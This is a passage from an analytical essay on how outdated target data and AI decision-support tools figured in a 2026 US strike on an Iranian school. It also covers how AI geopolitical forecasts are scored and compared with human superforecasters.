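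The Decoder also reports, citing the New York Times, that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the school got its own entrances and two years after the play area was visible on Google Earth, so it probably already showed a school. Newer imagery alone might not have saved the school, because someone also had to examine it and check whether the site's label was still correct.

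Accounts of that label differ. One person told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but couldn't say whether officials had confused the two. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carries a CNN report from March, describes a strike meant for a nearby IRGC facility. It is unclear whether planners targeted the school building because of its own label or hit it as part of a compound whose boundary had moved. In both versions, the data on file was about ten years out of date.

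### MIDB, MARS and the job of updating

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the database of potential targets. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number and one agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's record was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. When a DIA record is old, officers should verify it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and interprets satellite pictures. Central Command should then check what it receives. At least three organisations therefore had a chance to catch the error.

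The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated platform, MARS, is meant to replace it, but the switch is years late. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies as early as 2020. The age of the Minab record was not unusual. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, so other analysts' notes may have stayed outside it, as the 2019 note did.

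Old records are dangerous because small yearly changes add up. If a share c of all sites changes use each year and nobody updates the records, the share of records that are wrong after t years is:

share out of date = 1 − (1 − c)^t

If c is 2 per cent, an illustrative figure, about 13 per cent of records are wrong after seven years and 18 per cent after ten. A list of 1,000 targets with ten-year-old records would include about 183 sites whose use has changed. Many would still be military, such as a barracks that is now a depot, but some would not be.

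Analysts can't recheck everything, so they have to prioritize. The DIA has historically put Iran's missiles, China and North Korea ahead of Iran's navy. In the rush before the war, analysts first updated the records of moving targets that US forces were likely to strike early and of sites that threatened those forces directly. They turned to fixed facilities later and never reached the IRGC facility beside the school.

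That order makes sense if the aim is to catch a missile launcher before it drives away, but it should also have affected the strike list. If the check on a building can wait because the building neither moves nor threatens anyone, the attack on it can usually wait too. A naval base may be most valuable as a target on the first morning, before its sailors disperse, and President Trump had made Iran's navy a main target of the war. Both are reasons to check the base sooner. I have seen no report that anyone weighed the value of surprise against the age of this record.

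A force can also protect a school through a no-strike list, which names the places it must not attack. A man who had worked at the Pentagon told TribLive that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped after cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Harici, the cuts reduced Central Command's ten civilian-casualty specialists to one full-time employee. Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number. It is not publicly known whether the school was on the list. If it was not, a map that marks protected sites would presumably not have marked it.

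### Vetting and the bypassed warnings

Legal advisers review each planned target, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. Vetting the intelligence behind the target is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began formally vetting them. Three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

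The target should also have had a final review. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd to computer-vision software, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The weakness in this process is that the software checks a target only after a person becomes suspicious of it. A reviewer with an old label and no earlier image would have had little reason to request the comparison that could have exposed the error.

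According to Harici's account of a July CNN report, the MIDB and MARS databases both flagged information that needed updating before use, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined a strike list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these warnings as repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

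This is the most serious allegation about the strike, and it rests on a few anonymous people. It also doesn't include how many records carried a warning. If thousands did, an officer may have dismissed them all at once without looking at the entry for Minab, and the remedy is more analysts or a shorter list. If warnings were rare, somebody disregarded a specific doubt about Minab, and the remedy is a rule that blocks approval until somebody has answered the warning.

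### The dispute over AI's part

No published account shows that software analyzed the school and misclassified it as a naval building. The dispute is mainly about whether Maven suggested the site as a target and whether staff trusted Maven too much.

In the earliest reports, eleven days after the strike, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. The officials said new technology was unlikely to be the cause and a common kind of human error was more probable, but they stressed that the findings were preliminary.

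Albergotti, writing for Semafor a week later, went further, arguing that AI would probably not have made the mistake because it can take in far more information than analysts, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. Much of their account describes how such targeting normally works: the compound "would have been" a target chosen in advance and "likely" came from a list the US had compiled over decades. As for the claim that AI would have caught the error, the US already had software that compares images, but nobody has said that anyone ran it on this site.

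The Washington Post reported a larger role for Maven, saying that it suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning for the war. That account describes the campaign as a whole. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved in the school strike, and said he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list.

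Bloomberg's September report on the Pentagon's internal investigation shifted more of the blame to AI. The investigation traced the strike to outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time and excessive trust in AI, according to Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a summary in a Russian business newspaper. EconoTimes adds that, in Bloomberg's account, Maven recommended the school site as a target. This is the most direct reported link between the software and the building. How much it reveals about Maven's role depends on what "recommended" means, which outsiders can't check while the inquiry is unpublished. A vision model may have picked out the building in an image, or Maven may have ranked the site near the top of a list that already contained the old record.

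David Petraeus, a retired US general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot. Petraeus's belief and Cooper's policy are both compatible with Bloomberg's account, because an officer can make the final decision based only on a recommendation.

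Reports also disagree about the language model's role. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though these may have been the output of the whole platform. None of the three says what, if anything, Claude produced about Minab. If it did summarise the old record accurately, the summary would still have been out of date.

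I think these accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. In the most likely sequence, an old record labelled the building as military, Maven used that record and ranked the site among many others, and an officer approved it. The outdated record would then be the original error, and Maven would have passed it on, perhaps making the record look as if somebody had checked it.

US forces might well have hit the school without Maven, because the site was probably on an old list and commanders had warnings about old data. But Maven turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work, according to two people familiar with its use. Without it, the staff would probably have had fewer targets ready on the first morning and more time for each. To determine whether the strike would have happened without Maven, investigators would need a log showing when the site entered the strike list,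 which source it came from and what the approving officer saw on the screen.

### Belgrade in 1999, and what speed adds

In 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners ordered the strike, assuming the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", and that it had suffered because his staff were spread thin. In its report on Minab, The New York Times calls the embassy strike the biggest misstep of the Kosovo war.

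So several of the causes at Minab are older than current AI tools. In both Minab and Belgrade, the information was out of date, too few people were maintaining it, and the people who received it did not verify it. In Belgrade the CIA chose the right kind of target but matched it to the wrong building, while the building in Minab had belonged to the navy and its use had changed. More precise coordinates would not have saved the school, since the missile apparently went where planners had sent it.

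Volume is the clearest difference in 2026. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, about 460 a day. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the amount of data and number of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the staff who maintain it. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

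If a force strikes more targets without rechecking more records, strikes on civilian sites can rise much faster than strikes overall. Suppose a team can recheck 200 records a day, 2 per cent of records describe sites that have become civilian, and a recheck catches nine out of ten of these. At 200 strikes a day, the team checks every record and misses an average of 0.4 of the four civilian sites on the list. At 1,000 strikes a day, the list contains 20 civilian sites, but the team still checks only 200 records, so it catches an average of 3.6 and misses 16.4. Strikes have risen fivefold and strikes on civilian sites 41-fold, with no decline in the quality of the data or the analysts' work.

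A force can keep its target data current by rechecking its list in the months before a war. The US had decades to study Iran, but its analysts still couldn't finish rechecking the list before the first day of the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

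### What changed afterwards

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). By March the US was already bringing in extra analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that more AI and better links between databases would reduce such errors. For example, software could automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomaly to a person. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), a move in the same direction according to The Decoder.

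There is a good case for an automatic check, because it would cover sites that no reviewer has thought to question. In the example with 1,000 targets a day, a program might flag 18 of the 20 civilian sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49. The team would then have 67 flags to examine, well below its capacity of 200. If the analysts again recognised nine out of ten civilian sites, about 4 would go undetected each day instead of 16.

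Alerts about civilian sites depend on current data and on people who act on them. Public maps are useful where schools have websites and shops have listings, but a village clinic may have neither. Evidence of civilian use on a public map should therefore stop a strike until someone has investigated, but a lack of such evidence shouldn't be grounds for approving one. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings and commanders went ahead anyway. More alerts would not have helped if commanders had bypassed those too.

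A flag in Maven also does not correct the authoritative record in MIDB. Until the agency in charge of that record corrects it, planners who open the database will find the old label. An analyst who sees a flag, recognises a school and removes it from one day's strike list has protected it only for that day. The 2019 note shows what can happen when a correct observation stays in a separate tool, and the same could happen to flags in Maven unless each confirmed flag leads to a correction in MIDB. Whoever manages the new procedures should track how many flags lead to a corrected record and how long each correction takes.

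### A check before a record supports a strike

An officer who has to rely on a target record can ask three questions about it. The last column gives the answers for the Minab school, as far as they are known from published reports.

| Question | What counts as an answer | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| When did a sensor or a person last observe the site? | The date of the observation itself, which may be much older than the last review of the record | Imagery reportedly about seven years old |
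| What confirms its present use? | A recent image that an analyst has interpreted, or another source that doesn't draw on the target database | No confirmation known, and the school's website pointed the other way |
| Is any note or warning about the site unresolved? | A search that includes tools with no link to the database, and a written reply to each note | The 2019 note, and reported warnings about old data |

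The date of the last review is a poor substitute for the date of the last observation, because staff can review a record several times without looking at a new image. Confirmation, like a second screening tool, has to be independent. If Maven, a briefing slide and a language model's summary all repeat the label in MIDB, the officer still has only one source.

The maximum acceptable age of an observation depends on how fast sites change use and how many outdated records the commander will accept. If 2 per cent of sites change use each year and the commander will accept up to 1 per cent of records being out of date, the formula gives a limit of about six months. Most forces don't know the true rate, but they could estimate it by rechecking a random sample of a few hundred records.

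If any answer is missing, the site should come off the strike list until someone supplies it. A commander may have good reason to override this, but should do so in writing, one site at a time, and name the missing answer. Approving a whole list at once would bring back the problem CNN's sources described.

The rule would delay urgent strikes the least. When a drone is watching a missile launcher prepare to fire, the last observation is seconds old and the launcher's current use is clear. The rule would mainly delay strikes on fixed sites with old files. On the first day of a war, it could postpone hundreds of strikes, and some of the people and equipment would be gone by the time an analyst had checked the sites. Commanders would have to accept that loss in advance, because under first-day pressure they are likely to choose speed again.

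## Reading and scoring an AI forecast

An analyst can check a target record against a new photograph, but can't check a forecast until its deadline has passed. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Anyone acting on a forecast can judge it only by how well the same tool did on earlier questions and how closely those questions resemble the new one.

### From a question to a probability

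Forecasting software comes in two main kinds, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, call statistical and judgmental.

A statistical model of conflict works from a table in which each row might be one country in one month, with columns for deaths in fighting, protests, food prices and wars in neighbouring countries. The software finds combinations of values that tended to precede rebellions in the past and applies them to the current month. DARPA's 2007 early-warning system worked broadly this way. Rift, a commercial tool launched by the US firm Redpoint Advisors in late October 2026, also draws on a wide range of local data to estimate the risk of conflict and protests in a country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026).

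Such a model can cover every country every month, and its makers can test it on decades of past data. But it can use only what someone has recorded in its dataset. If a newspaper reports that a president has dismissed the commander of the palace guard, a human reader will see the significance at once, but the model's estimate won't change.

Judgmental forecasting can use that newspaper report, because a person or a language model reads whatever seems relevant and reasons towards a probability. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, does this in stages.

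A forecast needs a question with a definite answer, which "Is the government of X in danger?" lacks. "Will soldiers remove the president of X from office before 1 July 2027?" is better, although the user still has to say whether a resignation at gunpoint counts. Small ambiguities can change the probability a lot. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a question about whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A human expert put the chance at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the wording.

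Several agents, which are copies of a language model that can run searches, then work on the question separately. Each agent uses the results of one search to choose the next, then gives a probability and its reasoning. Alur and colleagues found that the quality of the search strongly affects the quality of the forecast. They use several agents because forecasts vary between runs, as one agent may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate.

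The system next has to combine the estimates. Suppose five agents put the chance of a coup at 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40 per cent. The average is 12 per cent. Averaging is hard to improve on. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers like the 40. They got better results by giving a "supervisor" model the narrower job of finding where the agents disagree and running new searches to settle those points. In this example, it might find that the fifth agent had mistaken a report of a 2021 coup for current news, and the final estimate would fall to about 5 per cent.

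The last stage corrects a habit of language models, which is to hedge towards 50 per cent. They may give 60 per cent to an event whose real chance is 85. Platt scaling, the correction that the AIA Forecaster uses, is easiest to follow in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

adjusted odds = k × (original odds)^a

The developers choose k and a to fit past questions with known answers. If k is 1 and a is 2, a forecast of 80 per cent (odds of 4) becomes 94 per cent (odds of 16), and a forecast of 10 per cent (odds of 1/9) becomes 1.2 per cent (odds of 1/81).

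That second change could be a problem for anyone who watches for rare events. The correction is right on average for the questions the developers used to fit it, which may be mostly about elections and interest rates. If the model's forecasts about coups are less hedged, the same formula would shrink a well-calibrated 10 per cent warning to a number too low to prompt action. Analysts would benefit from seeing the uncorrected estimate as well.

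### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because anyone can get a low score on easy questions.

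Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. To test this, an evaluator can collect all the forecasts of about 30 per cent, for example, and check whether about 30 per cent of those events occurred. Calibration is necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient.

Suppose 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) include 20 coups. One forecaster gives every country-year a 2 per cent chance of a coup. A second uses a tool that gives 50 of them a 30 per cent chance, and 15 of those have coups. The tool gives the other 950 a 0.5 per cent chance, and 5 of those have coups.

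| Forecast | Country-years | Coups | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1,000 | 20 | 20.00 | 0.0200 |
| Always 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.60 | 0.0196 |
| Tool, 30% group | 50 | 15 | 10.50 | |
| Tool, 0.5% group | 950 | 5 | 4.97 | |
| Tool, all cases | 1,000 | 20 | 15.47 | 0.0155 |

The tool beats the constant forecast by 0.0041, about a fifth of the distance between a useless forecast and a perfect one for events this rare. That distance is only 0.02, because a forecaster who never warns of any coup scores 0.0200 and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Comparing the improvement with a coin-flipper's score of 0.25 makes it look much smaller than it is.

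Both forecasters are well calibrated. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 2 per cent of the cases did have coups, yet it gives an ambassador no reason to worry about one country more than another. What it lacks is resolution, the ability to separate risky cases from safe ones. A standard way of splitting up the Brier score shows this:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

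Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and here it equals 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The constant forecast has no resolution and no calibration error, so its score is also 0.0196. The tool's resolution is 0.0041 and its calibration error is almost zero.

The tool's Brier score is 21 per cent lower than the constant forecast's, and the practical difference is large. An intelligence staff that can study only 50 country-years closely would catch about one coup if it chose them at random, and 15 if it chose the tool's 50. Suppose that moving embassy families out in time counts as a loss of 1 unit, and being caught unprepared by a coup as a loss of 10. The precaution is then worth taking when the chance of a coup is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. With the constant forecast the embassies never act, and 20 coups bring a loss of 200 units. With the tool they act 50 times and are caught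 unprepared five times, for a total loss of 100 units, half as much.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a war breaks out, a tool that gave it a 0.5 per cent chance scores 0.990 and a tool that gave it a 0.05 per cent chance scores 0.999, although the second put the odds of war ten times lower. A logarithmic score is more informative for the rarest and worst events, because it heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a near-zero probability to something that then happens.

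Rare events also take a long time to score. There are about 200 countries, so 1,000 country-years of forecasts take five years to collect. Even then, 15 coups in 50 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 44 per cent, and by that time the supplier will have replaced the model several times.

### How the best systems compare with people

Credentials are a poor guide to who forecasts well. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how often respected Cold War analysts disagreed about how the conflict was going and what would come next. Later research, which Alur and colleagues summarise, found that the average forecast of a crowd often beats experts, and that a few people, called superforecasters, consistently beat the crowd. Superforecasters are therefore the usual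 benchmark for AI.

The main public comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the best model tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and estimated that models would close it in November 2026.

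AI systems appear to have closed the gap with superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines several models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The comparison is weakened because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of each question set, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

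Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison on this ground and others. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. The people in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, hardly resemble the questions decision-makers ask. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post pointed out, the design also favours the people in one respect, because it compares a single AI system with the median of many superforecasters, and a median usually beats most of the individuals in it.

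Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids a stale baseline by having its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions in the same season. In the newest round, which Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100.

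The points come from a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 0.26 points means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 0.3 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, or about 18 per cent less probability, so the bots have improved a lot in a year.

However, the bot team included only the top ten bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An agency that buys one forecasting product should not assume it performs like the top ten bots.

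The Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots, has produced similar results. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, before the summer contest ended, a bot was in the lead and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

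Across these results, the best AI systems answer short-term questions about public events about as well as the best people. That is useful even if the systems don't improve. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for the forecast about colds and got it in five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An analyst could ask the same question about hundreds of border crossings every morning.

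It is less clear whether AI will surpass human forecasters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, more capable models will not estimate the probability of a coup much more accurately than is possible today.

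### Market prices and secret evidence

A forecaster can do well on market questions by copying the market. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, examined the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were one of Cassi's systems and the superforecasters' median, so this weakness is not limited to AI.

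Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve decisions matched the market's but did not improve on them. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The forecasts of a tool that works this way will shift when the market does, even if the market is overreacting to the news.

This matters for intelligence work because many of its questions, such as whether a particular brigade will defect by Friday, have no market. A tool whose skill came mostly from market prices would lose that skill on such questions, and the user couldn't tell this from its ForecastBench score.

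There is evidence that the systems do more than copy market prices. On 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, which would not have happened if it had only copied the market. The Metaculus results also support this, since the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, although they could have found prices for related events elsewhere. An agency could measure how much a tool depends on prices by running it on the same questions with and without access to market and betting sites.

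The evidence also differs. The AIA Forecaster searches high-quality news, and much of its skill comes from that search. An intelligence service's best evidence may be one intercepted call that no newspaper has reported. A tool on the public internet will not find that call, and an analyst who types it into a query has disclosed a secret. A tool on a classified network can read the intercept, but its record on public news does not show how well it weighs a different mix of sources, many of them fragmentary and some deceptive.

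The agency can remedy this by building its own record. It can have the tool answer a few dozen short-term questions a month from classified material, store each answer with its date, and score them as the deadlines pass. Analysts should answer the same questions before seeing the tool's figures.

### Past events and unfamiliar ones

Testing the tool on old crises is quicker but can give misleading results, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. A language model trained in 2025 can't give a true forecast of the July 2023 coup in Niger, because its training data almost certainly includes reports of the coup, and an instruction to ignore that information does not remove it. Alur and colleagues call this foreknowledge bias. The search tool can also introduce it by returning a page that has an old date but contains text added later. The team built software to detect such leaks,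 and also ran the AIA Forecaster on live markets whose outcomes nobody yet knew. It was also competitive there, but on a modest number of questions.

Statistical models have less of this problem because their makers can remove every row after a chosen date. A subtler version remains if the makers chose the columns after studying which countries had coups, because the test is then no longer blind.

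Forecasts of rare events such as coups are hard to test both quickly and reliably. A partial solution is to score the tool's live forecasts of more frequent events that often precede a coup, such as dismissals of generals, unpaid army wages or large protests. If a tool forecasts these events badly, it is unlikely to forecast coups well. Good results justify some trust in the tool, but its coup forecasts remain untested.

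Forecasts of events with few precedents are even harder to judge. In a July post, Alexander compared two AI forecasters' estimates of the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1 per cent and the other 2.2 per cent. No such treaty has existed, and Alexander notes that there is less data on how these systems handle long-term or very unusual events. Scores on elections and interest rates cannot settle whether 1 per cent is a better answer than 5 per cent.

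Forecasters with excellent records have done badly at predicting progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace most, while AI experts did better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. One surprise at 5 per cent proves little, since such events should happen one time in 20, but a run of errors in the same direction is much stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

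Good forecasters rely on base rates and on the assumption that things mostly stay as they are. Both can mislead them when a field changes quickly, and could do so in the first war that relies on a new weapon. In such cases, a specialist's dissent deserves more weight than the forecaster's general record suggests.

### Agreement between tools

As with screening tools, agreement between forecasting tools is confirmation only if their mistakes are independent. On the question about colds, one tool gave 7 per cent and the other 8.8 per cent, but both may use the same language model and articles, so they could make the same mistakes.

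The effect of shared mistakes on an average is easy to calculate. If each of n forecasts has a typical error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is:

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If each forecast has a typical error of 10 percentage points, averaging ten independent forecasts reduces the error to about 3 points. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten reduces the typical error only to 8 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just under 8. The quality of the individual forecasts also matters, as the poor result of the 274-bot team on Metaculus shows.

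A statistical model makes a better second opinion than another language model because it draws on different evidence. If a conflict model puts a country's coup risk at 3 per cent and the language model puts it at 15, an analyst can look for the reason. It may be a recent event missing from the conflict model's data, which favours the higher figure. It may also be a burst of alarming coverage about a country whose coups are no more frequent than its neighbours', which favours the lower figure, or a planted story.

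### Questions about what would happen if

Commanders usually want to know both the chance of an attack and how it would change if they sent a warship or opened talks. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such conditional questions about a year before his November post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that AI systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

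A correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about cause. Suppose that attacks follow 30 per cent of warship deployments and only 5 per cent of periods without one. A tool could accurately report that an attack is more likely if a warship is deployed. But navies send warships to places where they already expect trouble, so the figures don't show that deployments provoke attacks, and deployments may even prevent some. To find the effect of a deployment, the forecaster has to compare situations that were equally tense beforehand, with and without a deployment.

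An AI system could try this by splitting the forecast into many branches, one for each combination of factors such as tension, season and alliance, which would take a human team far too long. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. Checking such a forecast is difficult in principle, because nobody can rerun history without the ship. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Researchers could use the game to test whether a system confuses cause with correlation, but not to learn how a real government would react to the ship.

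### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. Alur and colleagues mention this in connection with financial markets. It may be the norm in security work, because warnings are usually meant to prevent something.

This makes the scores misleading. If governments act on the 50 warnings from the tool in the coup example and prevent 10 of the 15 coups, only 5 of the 50 cases have a coup. Forecasts of 30 per cent then come true 10 per cent of the time, and the tool looks badly overconfident. Its Brier score is 0.0115, while a constant forecast of 1 per cent, the new overall rate, would score 0.0099. The prevented coups therefore make the tool look worse than no tool at all by the usual measure.

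A forecast can also help to cause the event it predicts. For example, a tool might give a 40 per cent chance that a neighbour will attack. The army mobilises, and the neighbour sees the mobilisation and attacks first. The record then shows a successful warning, although the warning may have helped to cause the war. If developers retrain the tool on that record, it will learn to warn of attacks more readily.

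No formula fully corrects for this, but users can record who received each forecast, when, and what they did about it. Evaluators can then separately score the forecasts on which nobody acted, although those cases will differ from the others because people tend to act on the highest numbers. Whoever writes the question should also state its assumption. "Will the post fall within a week if we send no reinforcements?" remains meaningful after a commander sends them, even though nobody will learn the answer. Without "if we send no reinforcements", two officers may read the same 40 per cent differently, one as the risk before reinforcement and the other as the risk that remains afterwards.

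### Using a probability in an assessment

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a RAND paper, advises US government analysts to use forecasting to complement, not replace, their existing methods. These include structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for exposing and testing one's reasoning. The paper offers advice and not experimental results, so it doesn't show how much the combination improves accuracy.

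Two of the methods it names, scenario planning and red team analysis, fit well with forecasts. In scenario planning, analysts describe several ways a crisis could develop. They could attach a few precise questions to each, such as whether the neighbour will call up reservists before 1 March, and have a tool update the probabilities daily. A sudden change would suggest which scenario was unfolding. A red team, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, could take an event forecast at 5 per cent, assume it has happened, and work out what the forecaster must have missed.

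A commander needs scenarios to know what to prepare for, and probabilities because a remote danger can otherwise seem as pressing as a likely one.

Governments have paid for statistical forecasts of unrest since at least DARPA's programme in 2007. There seems to be no public account of an agency changing a decision because of a probability from a language model. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten still described government use of these newer systems as something to hope for. Agencies may well be using them in secret, but outsiders would then have no evidence of how well they have worked.

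Suppose an ambassador receives a forecast of a 12 per cent chance that soldiers will seize power within three months. Before acting on it, she should have her staff find out which event the figure refers to, when the tool last searched for evidence, and how often such coups have happened in comparable countries. If the usual rate is 0.5 per cent for three months, the tool's estimate is 24 times the usual rate, and the staff should be able to identify the evidence that justified the increase. If they can trace most of it to a single newspaper story, they can check the story.

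She also needs the tool's record on live questions of a similar kind, compared with the score of a constant base-rate forecast. She should see the separate estimates too, because an average of 12 per cent can come from five agents that all gave about 12 per cent, or from four that gave 2 per cent and one that gave 52. The staff should ask whether the figure assumes that the embassy and its allies do nothing.

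A forecast of 12 per cent doesn't determine what to do. If being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad as moving the families out, the threshold for moving them is 10 per cent, so they should go. But if the true figure could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 20 per cent, it could be above or below the threshold, and a cheap, reversible step such as booking the aircraft makes more sense than waiting for a more exact number. Closing the embassy would be far more damaging and might itself convince the plotters that the government is about to fall, so it should require a much higher probability and evidence that doesn't come from the tool.

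## Checking AI-assisted investigations and intelligence reports

Unlike a forecast, a report about a ship's cargo can be checked on the day officials read it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, officials almost checked one too late. An intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen of CNN reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

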